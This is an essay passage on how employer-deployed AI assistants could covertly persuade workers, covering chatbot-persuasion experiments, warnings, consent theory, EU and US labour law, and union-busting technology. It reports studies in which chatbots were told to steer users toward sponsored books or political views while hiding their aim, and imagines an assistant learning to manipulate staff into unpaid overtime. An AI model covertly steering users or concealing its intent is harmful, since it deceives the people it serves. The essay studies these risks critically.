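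The covert arguments may have been too slight to have a cumulative effect. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that named basic income came to 54 words, compared with 212 from the open chatbot. The user was also trying to do something else. The effect may also have worn off quickly. The estimate was 0.099 standard deviations among people whose conversations offered an opening to raise basic income within a day of the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had one within a week. But these groups depended on the topics people chose to discuss, so the comparison is not randomised.

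The number of persuasive conversations also varied too little between participants to test clearly whether repetition matters. On average, the covert group had 1.2 such conversations and moved by 0.034 standard deviations. If every conversation had the same effect, the third of participants with the most conversations would have moved only about 0.03 standard deviations further than the third with the fewest, a difference that a study of this size would probably miss. The result therefore doesn't rule out an effect of repetition or show what 50 or 100 such conversations would do.

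The experiment also did not test a model that its developer had post-trained to persuade, or a chatbot that slants its answers on many issues at once or draws on biased sources. Participants had used the chatbot for only three months in total and could have gone back to another at any time. They had also agreed in advance that they might see persuasive information, which may have put them on guard.

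### Influence on the task itself

The covert chatbot had to steer conversations towards a subject its users had not raised. An assistant can influence users more easily when they have already asked about the subject.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 people choose an e-book to keep, using either a search engine or a chatbot. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. With the search engine, 22.4 per cent of people chose a sponsored book, about what chance would produce. With a chatbot told to promote those books, 61.2 per cent did. When the chatbot was also told to hide its aim, fewer than one in ten people detected the steering.

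The result shows that covert influence can be strong when the user has asked for advice and has no settled preference. Most people don't care much which of several appealing books they get, so a chatbot might not redirect a firm political belief as easily.

Writing assistants can also influence people's opinions while helping them with a task. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant whose suggestions favoured one answer. The slant influenced both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests this happens because writers develop the ideas an assistant offers and so think less about other ideas. The paper acknowledges that it has not established cause and effect.

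### An assistant that employees have to use

In the closest workplace experiment, by Dong and colleagues, AI managers rated and paid people but did not try to persuade them of anything. What follows is therefore inferred from other settings.

An employer's assistant would have many more opportunities than the chatbot that Velez and colleagues built, where economic problems came up in 1.8 per cent of conversations. Staff ask a workplace assistant about work all day, and some ask directly about pay, leave or a coming reorganisation. When they do, it can answer at length without changing the subject. An employee who asks why there will be no pay rise this year is in much the same position as the person choosing a book, except that she probably cares more about the answer.

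A worker can't easily switch to another assistant, so her employer avoids the main penalty that Velez and colleagues expect a consumer company to face. She can still ignore the assistant's opinions, ask a colleague or use her own phone. An employer that bought the assistant to raise productivity would also lose some of that benefit if workers stopped trusting it.

Daily use could weaken AI's influence on beliefs as well as strengthen it. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paired people taking a quiz with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid to persuade them. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or a wrong one. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, people chose it 46 per cent of the time with Claude and 35 per cent of the time with a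 human. But Claude's influence declined as the quiz went on, while the human persuaders' influence did not. The researchers link the decline to people finding out that Claude was unreliable.

Employees can check some answers too. If they ask the assistant whether overtime will appear in the next pay packet, they will know within a month whether the answer was right. Answers about the company's order book or rival firms' pay are harder to check, and the German workers that Jäger and colleagues studied were already poorly informed about what they could earn elsewhere. If an assistant is reliable about everyday matters, workers could come to trust it and find its slanted answers on these subjects more convincing. It probably has less influence on what they believe about things they see for themselves, such as whether the team is short-staffed.

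The effect of a single assigned discussion may fade within about nine weeks. In the social-media test by Velez and colleagues, the shift in favour of social media had fallen to less than half its original size after five to eight weeks, and by nine weeks the researchers could no longer detect it. An employer could repeat the message before the effect faded, but no experiment has shown whether the effects of repeated discussions would build up or whether staff would grow tired of them.

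### Warnings

Warning people that chatbots can manipulate them seems to make them harder to sway. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a short warning on 3,208 Americans before they talked with a chatbot that argued against their political views. The warning was that language models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue. It cut the change in people's opinions by about 48 per cent, with a margin of error from 37 to 59 per cent, and did not significantly reduce their trust in AI generally.

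Some participants in the second study also learned which position the chatbot would argue for. This gave no detectable extra protection, but the study was fairly small and its results were less certain than the combined figure.

The content of a notice may matter more than its presence. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested both a label of this kind and a notice that the chatbot was trying to persuade them on British participants, and found that disclosing the intent reduced persuasion. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a "Sponsored" label made no significant difference. That may be because the label didn't tell people what the chatbot was trying to do, or because they didn't mind choosing a sponsored book.

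About half the effect remained after the warning, and nobody has shown that the protection lasts through months of daily use. A warning might also make people discount accurate information, such as a safety assistant's advice about a chemical. Orchinik and Rand say future studies should test whether warnings also weaken beneficial persuasion.

An employer that uses its AI assistant to persuade staff has little reason to warn them. But a union or regulator could warn them without seeing the system prompt, because the general warning worked about as well as the one that stated the chatbot's position.

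## What consent requires when the other party is an employer

A warning helps workers resist an assistant but gives them no say in whether the company uses one. Asking their permission seems to give them that say. Suppose a call centre wants to introduce an assistant that estimates each worker's mood from her voice and messages, and uses the estimate to decide when to praise her and when to suggest another hour of calls. The login screen shows a short description and an "I agree" button, which almost everyone presses. Whether the company has valid consent depends on what the workers understood and on what would have happened to anyone who refused.

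### Authorising and going along

The best-known account of consent comes from medicine, in Faden, Beauchamp and King's *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986). According to its chapter *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, a patient gives informed consent when she intentionally authorises a treatment, substantially understands what she is authorising, and is substantially free from control by others.

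A person can submit to an act without authorising it. A child who submits to a spanking from the school principal has not given the principal permission. Someone who authorises an act uses her right to decide in order to give another person the right to act, and accepts some responsibility for what follows. A call-centre worker who presses the button because she can't otherwise reach her calls may only be submitting.

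The chapter separates this from institutional consent, which is whatever satisfies the rules of a hospital or a legal system. Its example is Carol, a nineteen-year-old who decides after careful discussion to give a kidney to her injured twin. She has clearly authorised the operation, but in her state nobody under 21 can legally consent to surgery. At work, the mismatch is usually the reverse. The company's record of every click satisfies its policy, whether or not the workers meant to authorise anything.

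To understand what she is agreeing to, the worker needs to know that the software estimates her mood, that it uses the estimate to influence how long she works, and who else can see the estimate. She doesn't need to know how the software makes it. An engineer who had built the assistant would know the necessary facts without a leaflet, and a leaflet that nobody can follow doesn't help workers understand them. Competence is seldom a problem here, because nearly all adult employees are capable of making such a decision.

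Freedom from control is the hardest condition to meet at work. Mandava and Millum (2013), in *Manipulation in the Enrollment of Research Participants*, distinguish offers, which make a person better off if she agrees, from coercion, which makes her worse off if she refuses. They think a threat voids consent roughly when it leaves her no reasonable alternative. A new bonus of $50 a month for using the assistant would be an offer. Taking an existing $50 a month from people who refuse would be a threat, but many workers could resist it. Far fewer could resist a threat of dismissal, especially in the United States, where losing a job often means losing health insurance.

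Whether a proposal is an offer or a threat sometimes depends on the starting point. If the company raises everyone's pay by $50 except for those who refuse, the refusers are no worse off than they were last month. But if they were already due the raise, they are worse off than they ought to be, and the "offer" is a threat.

### Whether manipulation voids consent

The company may have manipulated the call-centre workers even though nobody has threatened them. The argument that manipulation would void their consent has three premises.

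1. A worker's consent gives her employer permission only if she gives it voluntarily.
2. She doesn't give it voluntarily if the employer controls her decision by illegitimate means.
3. An employer that manipulates her into agreeing controls her decision by illegitimate means.
4. Therefore, consent obtained by manipulation gives the employer no permission.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, medical ethicists widely accept the conclusion but agree much less about which influences are manipulative. The third premise is the weakest. A manager who announces the assistant over free doughnuts, knowing that people find it harder to refuse someone who has just fed them, is manipulating his staff a little. It would still be odd to say that nobody who ate a doughnut had really agreed to the assistant.

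Faden and Beauchamp place influences on a scale from persuasion, which doesn't control people, to coercion, which does. Manipulation can fall anywhere along the scale, and only the more controlling kinds void consent. Mandava and Millum object that the scale gives no way to identify those kinds, and they propose sorting manipulation by how it works.

Deceptive manipulation voids consent, because the person doesn't know what she is agreeing to. Motivational manipulation, which gets someone to act on a desire she would reject on reflection, usually doesn't void consent. In one example, a Hare Krishna member hands a passer-by a flower and then asks for a donation. The passer-by gives money only because she feels awkward, but she knows where it is going and could have walked on, so she can't demand it back later. Circumstantial manipulation, in which someone wrongly arranges the situation so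 that agreeing becomes the sensible choice, usually doesn't void consent either. If a man invites a friend to an expensive restaurant and deliberately leaves his wallet at home, he behaves badly, but the friend who pays has still validly consented to paying.

A company that introduced its AI assistant at a meeting where hand-picked enthusiasts spoke first would be using motivational manipulation. Mandava and Millum discuss a similar way of recruiting mothers in the Gambia to a vaccine trial. They would count the resulting consent as valid, but would still say the company had wronged its staff unless its goal was important enough and no better method was available. Higher sales are unlikely to be an important enough goal.

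Bromwich and Millum (2018), in *Lies, Control, and Consent*, argue that even a lie about something trivial voids consent if the truth would have changed the person's answer and the liar had reason to think so. Suppose a company tells workers that managers can't see their mood scores, when they can. The company knows that some workers would refuse consent if they knew the truth, so by lying it makes the decision for them.

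The philosopher Neil Manson thinks that deception, like a threat, can be too weak to void consent. On his view, it matters how easily the deceived person could have been indifferent to the truth. A worker who only slightly prefers to keep her mood private has lost less control than one for whom privacy is a matter of principle. Bromwich and Millum reply that what she might have preferred in slightly different circumstances is irrelevant, because she did care and the lie got her to agree.

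This reply is convincing about lies, but it raises a problem for the treatment of guilt and awkwardness in the earlier paper, which Millum also co-wrote. If a lie controls someone because it tips her decision, an appeal to guilt that tips her decision seems to control her too. The best answer is that the guilty person still knows what she is agreeing to, but then the lie undermines consent by leaving her ignorant rather than by controlling her. Mandava and Millum also based their test of control on threats, so it was likely to count only similar influences as controlling. A friendly request at the end of each of twenty long shifts, for example, might wear a worker down without ever removing her option to refuse.

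An employer can avoid much of this dispute by asking again when the pressure is gone. *Consent's Been Framed* similarly argues that framing effects, in which the wording of the options changes people's answers, can undermine consent in medicine, but that removing them solves the problem. The call centre could confirm each agreement a week later, using a private form that makes "no" as easy to choose as "yes".

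Consent is also harder to judge when the company itself doesn't know what the assistant will do. Bromwich and Millum discuss a woman who agrees to store a friend's antique skis, which, unknown to either of them, once belonged to Stalin. She would have refused had she known, but her consent is valid because the friend had no information to withhold. An assistant that learns from experience might learn to praise workers after upsetting calls because that produces the most unpaid overtime. The company might be as unaware of this as the friend was of the skis' history, but it could check its records, like the company behind the streak counter, while the friend had no reason to research the skis. Excusing the company's ignorance would give companies a reason not to check.

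### Fifteen people and an imaginary app

In *Can Workers Meaningfully Consent to Workplace Wellbeing Technologies?* (2023), Chowdhary, Suh and colleagues asked people how they would respond to a request of this kind. Their hypothetical app, Amellio, would collect data through a work computer and a wearable sensor and tell employees about their own wellbeing. Using it would be optional, but managers would encourage it.

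The researchers recruited 15 people from 10 organisations in the United States, Britain, Canada and India, and held six sessions of about 90 minutes. One session had only one participant because of a late rescheduling, so it became an interview. Participants discussed consent using a model from sexual ethics, which says consent should be freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific. They then saw sketches of possible improvements, including a clearer consent screen, a conversation with a manager and one of the app's developers, and a law on employees' health data.

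The conversation with the manager was meant to let workers raise concerns, but several participants thought it would put them at risk. One former union organiser said attending would identify a person as someone with concerns. Another participant, who is autistic, would not want to explain to a manager why the app might misread him. Some thought people might agree to avoid disappointing their manager. One participant saw no problem if the company asked everyone, but objected to it approaching individuals.

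A better consent screen would also leave some problems unsolved. Participants pointed out that an employer that owns the computer might see who had opened the app, even if it couldn't see their data. They wanted assurances that refusing would carry no penalty and that managers would not know who had signed up. One suggested that an employer that cared about health could give each worker $500 to spend on it without asking how they spent it.

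Participants did not agree on everything in the model. Some said they often share data without enthusiasm because they want the service, and saw nothing wrong with that. The requirement that consent be free of all influence is also too strict if taken literally, because it would rule out a colleague's good advice.

The study helps identify reasons people might agree against their wishes, but it can't show how often they do. The app was imaginary, and most participants worked in technology, so they may know more about data and have better alternatives than a call-centre worker. The researchers did the work at Microsoft Research and recommended further studies with people outside the technology industry.

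The findings also don't justify assuming that every worker who accepts such an app has been pressured into it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against using worries about manipulation to dismiss the choices of people whose needs one doesn't understand. Some workers might value an early sign that they are exhausted. A company could find out whether workers feel free to refuse by looking at how many do and what happens to them. If nobody refuses, or if those who refuse stop getting promoted, a signature is poor evidence of consent.

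### Agreeing in advance to undisclosed influence

A company might say it can't describe every message beforehand, because the assistant keeps learning or because encouragement works less well when people expect it. It could instead ask workers to agree now to being influenced later without being told at the time.

Such an agreement could be valid. Faden and Beauchamp say that people can authorise others broadly, within general guidelines, or narrowly, for one specified procedure. A patient could even choose to leave every treatment decision to her doctor. Participants in Velez and colleagues' eight-week experiment gave this kind of broad consent to seeing persuasive information.

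A broad agreement still needs limits that the worker understands. If she agrees to unannounced encouragement to finish a certificate she has chosen, she knows what the messages are for. If she agrees to messages that "support engagement", she could later find the assistant discouraging her from taking holidays or joining a union. The company should therefore state the aim, who benefits, which subjects are off limits and when the agreement ends. It must be honest about these terms, because lying about them would void the agreement. It is less clear whether people can agree to be lied to within such limits. Mandava and Millum note that ethicists still disagree about when researchers may deceive volunteers about the purpose of a study.

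The company can't make up for a missing agreement by showing that workers approved afterwards. Bromwich and Millum argue that a person's later change of attitude doesn't make a past decision any less controlled. The assistant may also have produced that approval. In his essay *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that consent can be less than fully effective when unjust pressure has shaped the preferences behind it.

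The same danger affects the right to withdraw. An assistant that can detect when a worker is thinking of withdrawing could remind her of her progress, or offer her a break just before the renewal date. In practice, she would need a way to withdraw without using the assistant, such as a form that goes to a union representative or an independent administrator. The agreement should also expire on a fixed date, so that she is released if she does nothing. After it ends, she should be able to see what the assistant sent her and why.

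People who are asked to renew their consent too often start approving automatically, as one of Chowdhary's participants said of cookie notices. A yearly renewal after a break from the assistant might work better. Withdrawing consent stops further messages and can lead the company to delete data, but it doesn't undo a change of opinion. In the social-media test by Velez and colleagues, the effect of one discussion was no longer detectable after nine weeks, so a break of about three months might let workers decide with less of the assistant's influence. The effects of months of daily use could last longer, though.

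### European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and as easy to withdraw as to give. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, said in its 2020 guidelines that employees can consent freely only in exceptional circumstances, when refusing has no adverse consequences at all. For example, when a film crew wants to film part of an office, employees can agree to appear in the background if those who decline are given equivalent desks elsewhere during filming.

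These doubts give workers only limited protection, because consent is just one of several legal grounds for using personal data. The Article 29 Working Party, the board's predecessor, says in its *WP29 opinion on data processing at work* that employers can sometimes rely on the employment contract or their own legitimate interests instead, if the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. A regulator may therefore find that the workers' consent was invalid but the monitoring was still lawful. Using health data requires an additional justification, and an employer's legitimate interests are not enough.

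Employers that rely on consent regardless can be fined. In 2019 the Greek regulator fined the accountancy firm PwC €150,000 for doing so with its staff (Blake Morgan, *€150,000 GDPR fine for wrongly using consent as a basis for processing*). Asking for consent in such cases can also mislead employees into thinking they can stop the processing by withdrawing it.

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies even if a worker consents. The exceptions are narrow under the European Commission's guidelines, so an employer can't use them for general monitoring of stress or to look for signs of burnout. The ban doesn't cover a system that detects a sleepy driver, because fatigue counts as a physical state rather than an emotion.

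The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or typing rhythm. The call centre would violate it if its assistant estimated a worker's mood from her voice, but not if it did so from the words in her messages. That is a large gap now that language models can infer a great deal from a few sentences. The ban on manipulative AI might still apply, but only if the influence was likely to cause significant harm. The GDPR would apply to both kinds of estimate.

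The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further for people who find work through digital platforms. Platforms may not use automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process personal data about a worker's emotional or psychological state, whatever the source. They also may not use these systems to process data about private conversations, or to predict from personal data whether someone will exercise a fundamental right, such as the right to join a union. The directive's preamble explains that platform workers often can't refuse consent without harming their contractual relationship.

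A streak counter that records only when a courier is online might not fall under these prohibitions. But the directive also bars platforms from using automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on platform workers with an employment relationship, and a counter that keeps an exhausted courier on the road seems to do that.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a country is late, a courier normally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. A call-centre employee who doesn't work through a platform gets none of these extra protections, although an assistant could read her messages in the same way.

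### Collective consent

The usual argument for letting unions consent on workers' behalf is that a worker who refuses the assistant alone risks her manager's displeasure, but if the whole workforce refuses, the company has to negotiate or do without it. A union can also pay for an expert to examine the software and can put workers' questions to the company without revealing who asked them. Participants in Chowdhary's focus groups made similar suggestions, including group discussions and a third party that represents only workers.

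Some legal systems already give workers a collective say. German works councils, which employees elect, have a right of co-determination over technical devices that can monitor behaviour or performance. In the United States, the National Labor Relations Board, the agency that oversees union elections, ruled in 1997 that an employer had to bargain with a union before installing hidden cameras at work.

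Collective agreement doesn't fully replace individual consent. A worker who voted against the AI assistant has not authorised anyone to estimate her mood, and the union may have accepted the assistant in return for a pay rise that matters more to other members. A majority can reasonably decide shift patterns or output targets, because everyone has to work under one rule. Mood monitoring doesn't have to apply to everyone, so the union could negotiate the terms and each worker could still refuse.

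The remedy also depends on workers being free to decide whether to form a union, because an employer that can influence that decision can influence every collective agreement that might follow.

### What employers do during union campaigns

In *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing*, Reiber, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied how employers used digital technology against recent union campaigns at Amazon, Starbucks and Boston University. They collected 142 documents, including news reports, organisers' accounts, academic studies and legal filings. They sorted the cases they found into four tactics: monitoring workers, keeping them apart, flooding them with anti-union messages and replacing union labour.

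| Campaign | Documents | Monitoring | Keeping apart | Anti-union messages | Replacing labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 58 | 16 | 12 | 10 | 9 |
| Starbucks | 54 | 10 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Boston University | 30 | 7 | 2 | 6 | 5 |

The table shows that the tactics recurred in three very different workplaces, but it can't show how common they are. Reiber and colleagues chose campaigns in which earlier reports had found that technology played a significant role. They did not search for employers' statements or counter-arguments, so innocent explanations for some of the conduct may be missing. The first author took part in the Boston University campaign and had written, or was quoted in, some of the documents, which the paper acknowledges as a possible source of bias.

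In July 2026, two advocacy organisations, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the National Institute for Workers' Rights, published *Who's Got the Power?*, a paper by Frerick, Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji on what it calls algorithmic unionbusting. The paper uses the same four categories and draws on Reiber's study, so the two are not independent evidence. It describes reports that Whole Foods, which Amazon owns, ranked its stores by how likely they were to unionise, using more than two dozen measures, including staff turnover, racial diversity and distance from a union office. The meal-kit company HelloFresh reportedly tracked social media posts about a union campaign and reported them as spam.

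The broadest figures come from surveys of union organisers, who reported electronic surveillance of workers in 14 per cent of union elections in 1999 and 32 per cent in 2021. Organisers may notice surveillance more when they expect it, or miss it when it is well hidden. Digital monitoring also became more common in workplaces generally over those years. The surveys support the claim that monitoring during campaigns increased, but they don't show how many votes it changed.

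Monitoring can affect a union campaign without persuading anyone that unions are bad. A worker who thinks her employer logs her conversations may avoid talking to an organiser, and so never hear the case for joining. Software can also block conversations between workers. According to leaked plans, Amazon considered a staff chat app that would block messages containing words such as "union" and "pay raise". The plans do not show that Amazon ever blocked a message.

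There is much less evidence of AI-written persuasion. Frerick and colleagues describe a "digital captive audience", in which employers put anti-union messages into the email, chat and scheduling apps that workers need for their jobs. These apps are new ways to deliver messages that a manager or consultant could have written. Their use doesn't show that employers have language models argue with staff about unions, or that such arguments work. The experiments on political persuasion make it plausible that a chatbot could change some votes, but they did not test this.

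Monitoring data is a particular concern when a persuasive assistant can use it. A company that knows which employees are undecided, and what they have complained about, could have its assistant give each of them a different argument. Personalisation added little in the *Levers* study, so the company might gain less from tailoring the argument than from knowing whom to approach. An investigator could check for such targeting by comparing what the assistant told undecided workers with what it told everyone else.

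### The employer's right to speak

Employers have a reasonable case for arguing back during a union campaign. Workers deciding whether to unionise need to know about dues, possible strikes, and what bargaining can't guarantee, and an organiser might not mention these. Organisers can also visit workers at home, which employers generally aren't allowed to do during an election campaign. If employers had to stay silent, some workers would hear only one side.

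American law gives this argument a lot of weight. Since 1947, the National Labor Relations Act has protected an employer's views and arguments about unions, as long as they contain no threat of reprisal or promise of benefit. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Brown* (2008), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that stopped employers from using state funds to argue for or against unions, partly because Congress had wanted open debate.

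But in *NLRB v. Gissel Packing* (1969), the court also recognised that employees depend on their employer for their living and so may pick up threats that a more disinterested listener would dismiss. An employer may therefore predict that a union will lead to closures only if it bases the prediction on objective facts and describes consequences beyond its control. An AI assistant that speculated about job losses whenever someone mentioned a union could easily break this rule, even if nobody had told it to threaten anyone.

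A right to speak also doesn't include a right to make people listen. In November 2024, in a case involving Amazon, the NLRB ruled that employers may not threaten workers with discipline to make them attend meetings about unionisation. Employers could still hold such meetings if they told workers in advance that attendance was voluntary, that nobody would suffer for staying away, and that the company would not record who came. The dissenting member thought the ruling violated employers' freedom of speech.

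The ruling overturned a position the board had held since 1948, and a later board or a federal court could overturn the ruling. At least ten states have passed their own bans, but these face legal challenges too. A federal judge suspended California's ban in September 2025 while a lawsuit against it continued.

These rules are hard to apply to an AI assistant. A worker who asks it about union dues has chosen to listen, but one who must read an anti-union message before she can clock in has no choice. The condition about attendance is harder to meet, because workplace software usually records who opened a message and what they asked next. An employer that wants to follow the spirit of the 2024 ruling would have to keep questions about unions out of its logs or send them to a service it doesn't control.

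American labour law also tolerates more lying than the philosophers' account of consent does. Since 1982, the NLRB has generally declined to overturn elections because of misleading campaign statements, reasoning that workers can recognise propaganda and judge it for themselves. If a company's AI assistant gives staff a false figure for union dues, the vote will probably stand, even if the truth would have changed the result. The rule assumes that workers know they are hearing one side of a campaign, so it is much harder to defend when the false figure comes from the same assistant that correctly answers their questions about holidays and pay.

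## Whether acceptance counts when power has produced it

In a hypothetical town with one factory, the company gives every child an AI tutor at the age of five. The tutor teaches reading and arithmetic well and never lies. It also praises loyalty, picks stories in which people find happiness close to home, and doesn't pursue questions about other towns. By the age of twenty, nearly everyone wants a job at the factory and gets one. The pay is a fifth lower than for the same work elsewhere, and the managers live in much better houses. The workers would still vote against any change, and they sincerely thank the managers at a dinner every year.

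Nobody has threatened these workers, they aren't unhappy, and they would gladly sign any consent form. Even if the company raised their low pay to the level of other towns, many people would still feel uneasy, probably because of how the workers came to want what they want.

### Two novels about contented people

Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) describes a state that grows people in bottles and fits each one to a caste. It plays recordings to sleeping children to teach them to be glad they are in their own caste and not another. Adults take a drug called soma when they are upset. One of the rulers, Mustapha Mond, has read Shakespeare and the Bible, which the state forbids to everyone else.

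The psychologist B. F. Skinner meant his novel *Walden Two* (1948) as an attractive proposal. In it, about a thousand people live in a rural community that trains children from infancy, mainly through rewards, to be patient and cooperative. Adults work about four hours a day, and the planners who run the community live no better than anyone else. Its founder, Frazier, says that members nearly always do what they want, because the community has made sure they want what is good for themselves and for one another.

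It's easy to object to Huxley's state, which drugs people and breeds some of them to be stupid. Skinner's community does neither, and its members may leave. The remaining objection is that the planners decided what the members would want. This is more worrying because the people in charge of the community's rules also decide every challenge to them. A member who disagrees with its code can complain to the managers and then to the planners, but she may not argue about it with the other members.

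### Williams's principle

The British philosopher Bernard Williams thought that novels like Huxley's help us see the force of what he called the critical theory principle, after a tradition of social thought that grew out of Marxism. The principle, which he discusses in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), holds that accepting a justification of coercive power counts for nothing if that power produced the acceptance. The argument for it has three premises.

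1. Being able to force people to do something doesn't give anyone the right to do so.
2. Anyone who claims authority over people, and doesn't merely overpower them, owes them a justification.
3. If the same power makes people accept the justification, their acceptance shows only that the power is effective.
4. Therefore, their acceptance does not help to justify the power.

Williams treated the first premise as an axiom. He illustrated the second with the Spartans, who regarded the Helots they had enslaved as enemies and at one time renewed a declaration of war on them whenever new officials took office. The Spartans did not claim that the Helots ought to obey, so they offered no justification. Most governments and employers do claim that people under them ought to obey.

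The third premise is the hardest to apply because, as Williams admitted, it is difficult to decide when power has "produced" acceptance in the relevant sense. If Weber was right that every system of authority cultivates belief in its own legitimacy, no authority could satisfy a principle that ruled out all such cultivation.

The conclusion is also modest, because it rules out only one piece of evidence. If the factory is safe, well run and good for the town, the company can defend itself on those grounds, but it can't cite the thanks it receives at the annual dinner.

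Williams had drawn a stronger conclusion in *Truthfulness, Liberalism, Critique*, a chapter of his book *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002). There he suggested that if the power of the better-off is the basic cause of the worse-off accepting an arrangement, the arrangement is to that extent unjust. He supported this by imagining how the worse-off might think the matter through. In the factory town, the reasoning would go like this:

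- The workers believe that the division of pay and power is basically fair.
- They realise that they believe this only because the company's tutor taught them to.
- They notice that the company has the authority to teach them about fairness only if the arrangement that put it in charge is already fair.
- They see why the managers would believe and teach this even if it were false, since the managers benefit from it.

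The tutor's lessons then give the workers no reason to think the arrangement is fair. Arithmetic lessons are different, because the company has no obvious motive to teach arithmetic wrongly and the pupils learn to check their own sums. The managers may be sincere, and Williams thought the most interesting cases were those in which both sides believe the same story.

Getting from "we have no reason to think this is fair" to "this is unfair" takes a further step. Williams answers that the workers already knew the managers were better off. Without the justification, they see only that one group lives better than another and controls what the other thinks. This is convincing when the workers earn a fifth less than they could elsewhere. It is less convincing in *Walden Two*, where the planners have more power but no more comfort. The weaker claim, that we have no reason to think the arrangement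 is fair, still applies there, so the members' contentment doesn't prove that the planners should be in charge.

### Judges in their own case

Rossi defends a version of the principle that doesn't depend on a view about justice or freedom. A journal editor would be reckless to use an author's review of her own article, even if she were its best critic, because self-review is not a reliable way to find mistakes. Rossi thinks stories that justify a power are unreliable in the same way if that power has spread them, even if the powerful deserve their position and don't intend to mislead anyone.

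This gives people a reason to withdraw any support that rests on the story, but it doesn't show that the institution is bad, because someone else may have a better argument for it. Rossi can therefore avoid the genetic fallacy, the mistake of treating a belief's bad origin as proof that no good argument supports it.

Researchers can look for beliefs that power has produced by tracing who spread them or by checking them against the facts. In apartheid South Africa, for instance, historians and ethnographers could easily disprove official stories about ethnic origins. An error like that is a reason to investigate, though it doesn't prove that power produced the belief.

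Rossi accepts that this reasoning counts against hierarchy in general, including in families. His own example is "Father knows best", a belief that children shouldn't trust when a patriarchal family has drilled it into them. He regards these radical implications as a strength. But he leaves open how unreliable a process must be before people should disregard its results. This matters because a union also judges in its own case when it tells workers that they need a union. Claims by a union or a company are less worrying if the other side can answer them.

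The comparison with reviewing also has a limit. If the author's review contains a proof that anyone can check, the editor can check the proof and disregard who wrote it. Likewise, the more easily workers can verify what a company tells them, the less it matters that the company benefits if they believe it.

### Whether the principle detects domination

Williams was a political realist, who wanted to judge politics by standards that come from politics itself, not from a prior moral theory. His main standard was whether rulers govern people or merely dominate them. He used the critical theory principle to detect domination that looks like consent.

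Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, argues that the principle actually detects circular reasoning, which can occur without domination. Suppose a ruler discriminates against a group of outsiders. This makes everyone else feel they share an identity with the ruler, and out of loyalty they accept the ruler's right to rule. The ruler's power has produced their acceptance, so the principle discounts it. But the ruler has used that power against the outsiders, not the insiders, and may share the insiders' bias. Aytac compares the insiders to a woman who starts going out later at night and becomes careless after a police officer arrests a violent man. The arrest influenced her without coercing her.

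Aytac's revised principle discounts people's acceptance only if the same power alone produced it and that power acts on those people, directly or indirectly. The principle would still cover indoctrination in compulsory schools, because the state can take children away from parents who refuse to send them. It would also cover censorship, because the state coerces editors to control what readers know.

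Similarly, a company that treats its permanent staff much better than its agency workers may win the permanent staff's loyalty. On Aytac's view, the company isn't dominating the permanent staff by doing this, but their loyalty would be poor evidence that the company is fair. The objection therefore limits what the principle can show about domination, but it doesn't affect Rossi's point about reliability.

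Rossi also replies on behalf of realism that people can't tell whether they live under genuine authority or disguised domination if the powerful have distorted their picture of society. Whether their beliefs are reliable is therefore already a political question. *Bernard Williams and the basic legitimation demand* (Hall 2015) defends Williams's wider theory against the charge that it relies on unstated moral claims. That dispute matters less to anyone willing to use moral premises openly, such as the premise that nobody should be under another's power without knowing it.

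Ilaria Cozzaglio and Amanda Greene, whom Rossi criticises, go further than Aytac and say a realist should drop the principle. They follow Weber in thinking that a power can be legitimate when its conduct fits its subjects' values, even if it helped to create those values. Greene points out that this fit allows a society to be stable with little brutality, and the factory town is better than a town under armed guard. But outsiders can confirm that a town is peaceful without asking the workers what they think of the managers, so the peace doesn't show that the workers' approval counts in itself.

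### Schools teach loyalty too

The main objection to the principle is that every belief has social causes, and people learned many of their best beliefs from someone with power over them. Newey (2019), in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loops*, gives the example of Boyle's Law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume. Schools may force pupils to learn the law, but that doesn't make it false or mean pupils are wrong to accept it. Schools also teach habits of obedience, and not only in citizenship classes.

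Williams accepted all this. He called much successful education "a benign form of seduction", in which a good teacher replaces compulsion with other powers of persuasion. He objected to beliefs that people hold *only* because of the power of someone who benefits from those beliefs. A belief that power only slightly influenced doesn't fit this description. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot barely moved participants' opinions, so it would be wrong to dismiss those opinions as the chatbot's work. Fifteen years with a tutor could have a much larger effect, but nobody has measured it.

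Williams also warned against assuming that the powerful caused a belief just because it benefits them. German workers' pessimism about what they could earn elsewhere benefits employers, but Jäger and colleagues did not show that employers created it. Investigators can more easily establish whether an AI system caused a belief than whether a whole culture did, because they can read the system's instructions and records and compare people who used different versions of it.

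A defender of the society in *Brave New World* could stop appealing to its citizens' acceptance and argue instead that no large society can survive if its members fully understand it. Williams thought a reasonable person could believe this, though he hoped it was false. But if Mond's defence is that deception is necessary, his subjects' contentment does not help justify his rule.

### Three tests

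Philosophers have proposed several tests to separate acceptable from unacceptable influence. The table applies three of them to a school that teaches children their country's constitution is fair, a company that explains a pay freeze and opens its accounts, and the company chatbot that mentions falling orders but not rising profits.

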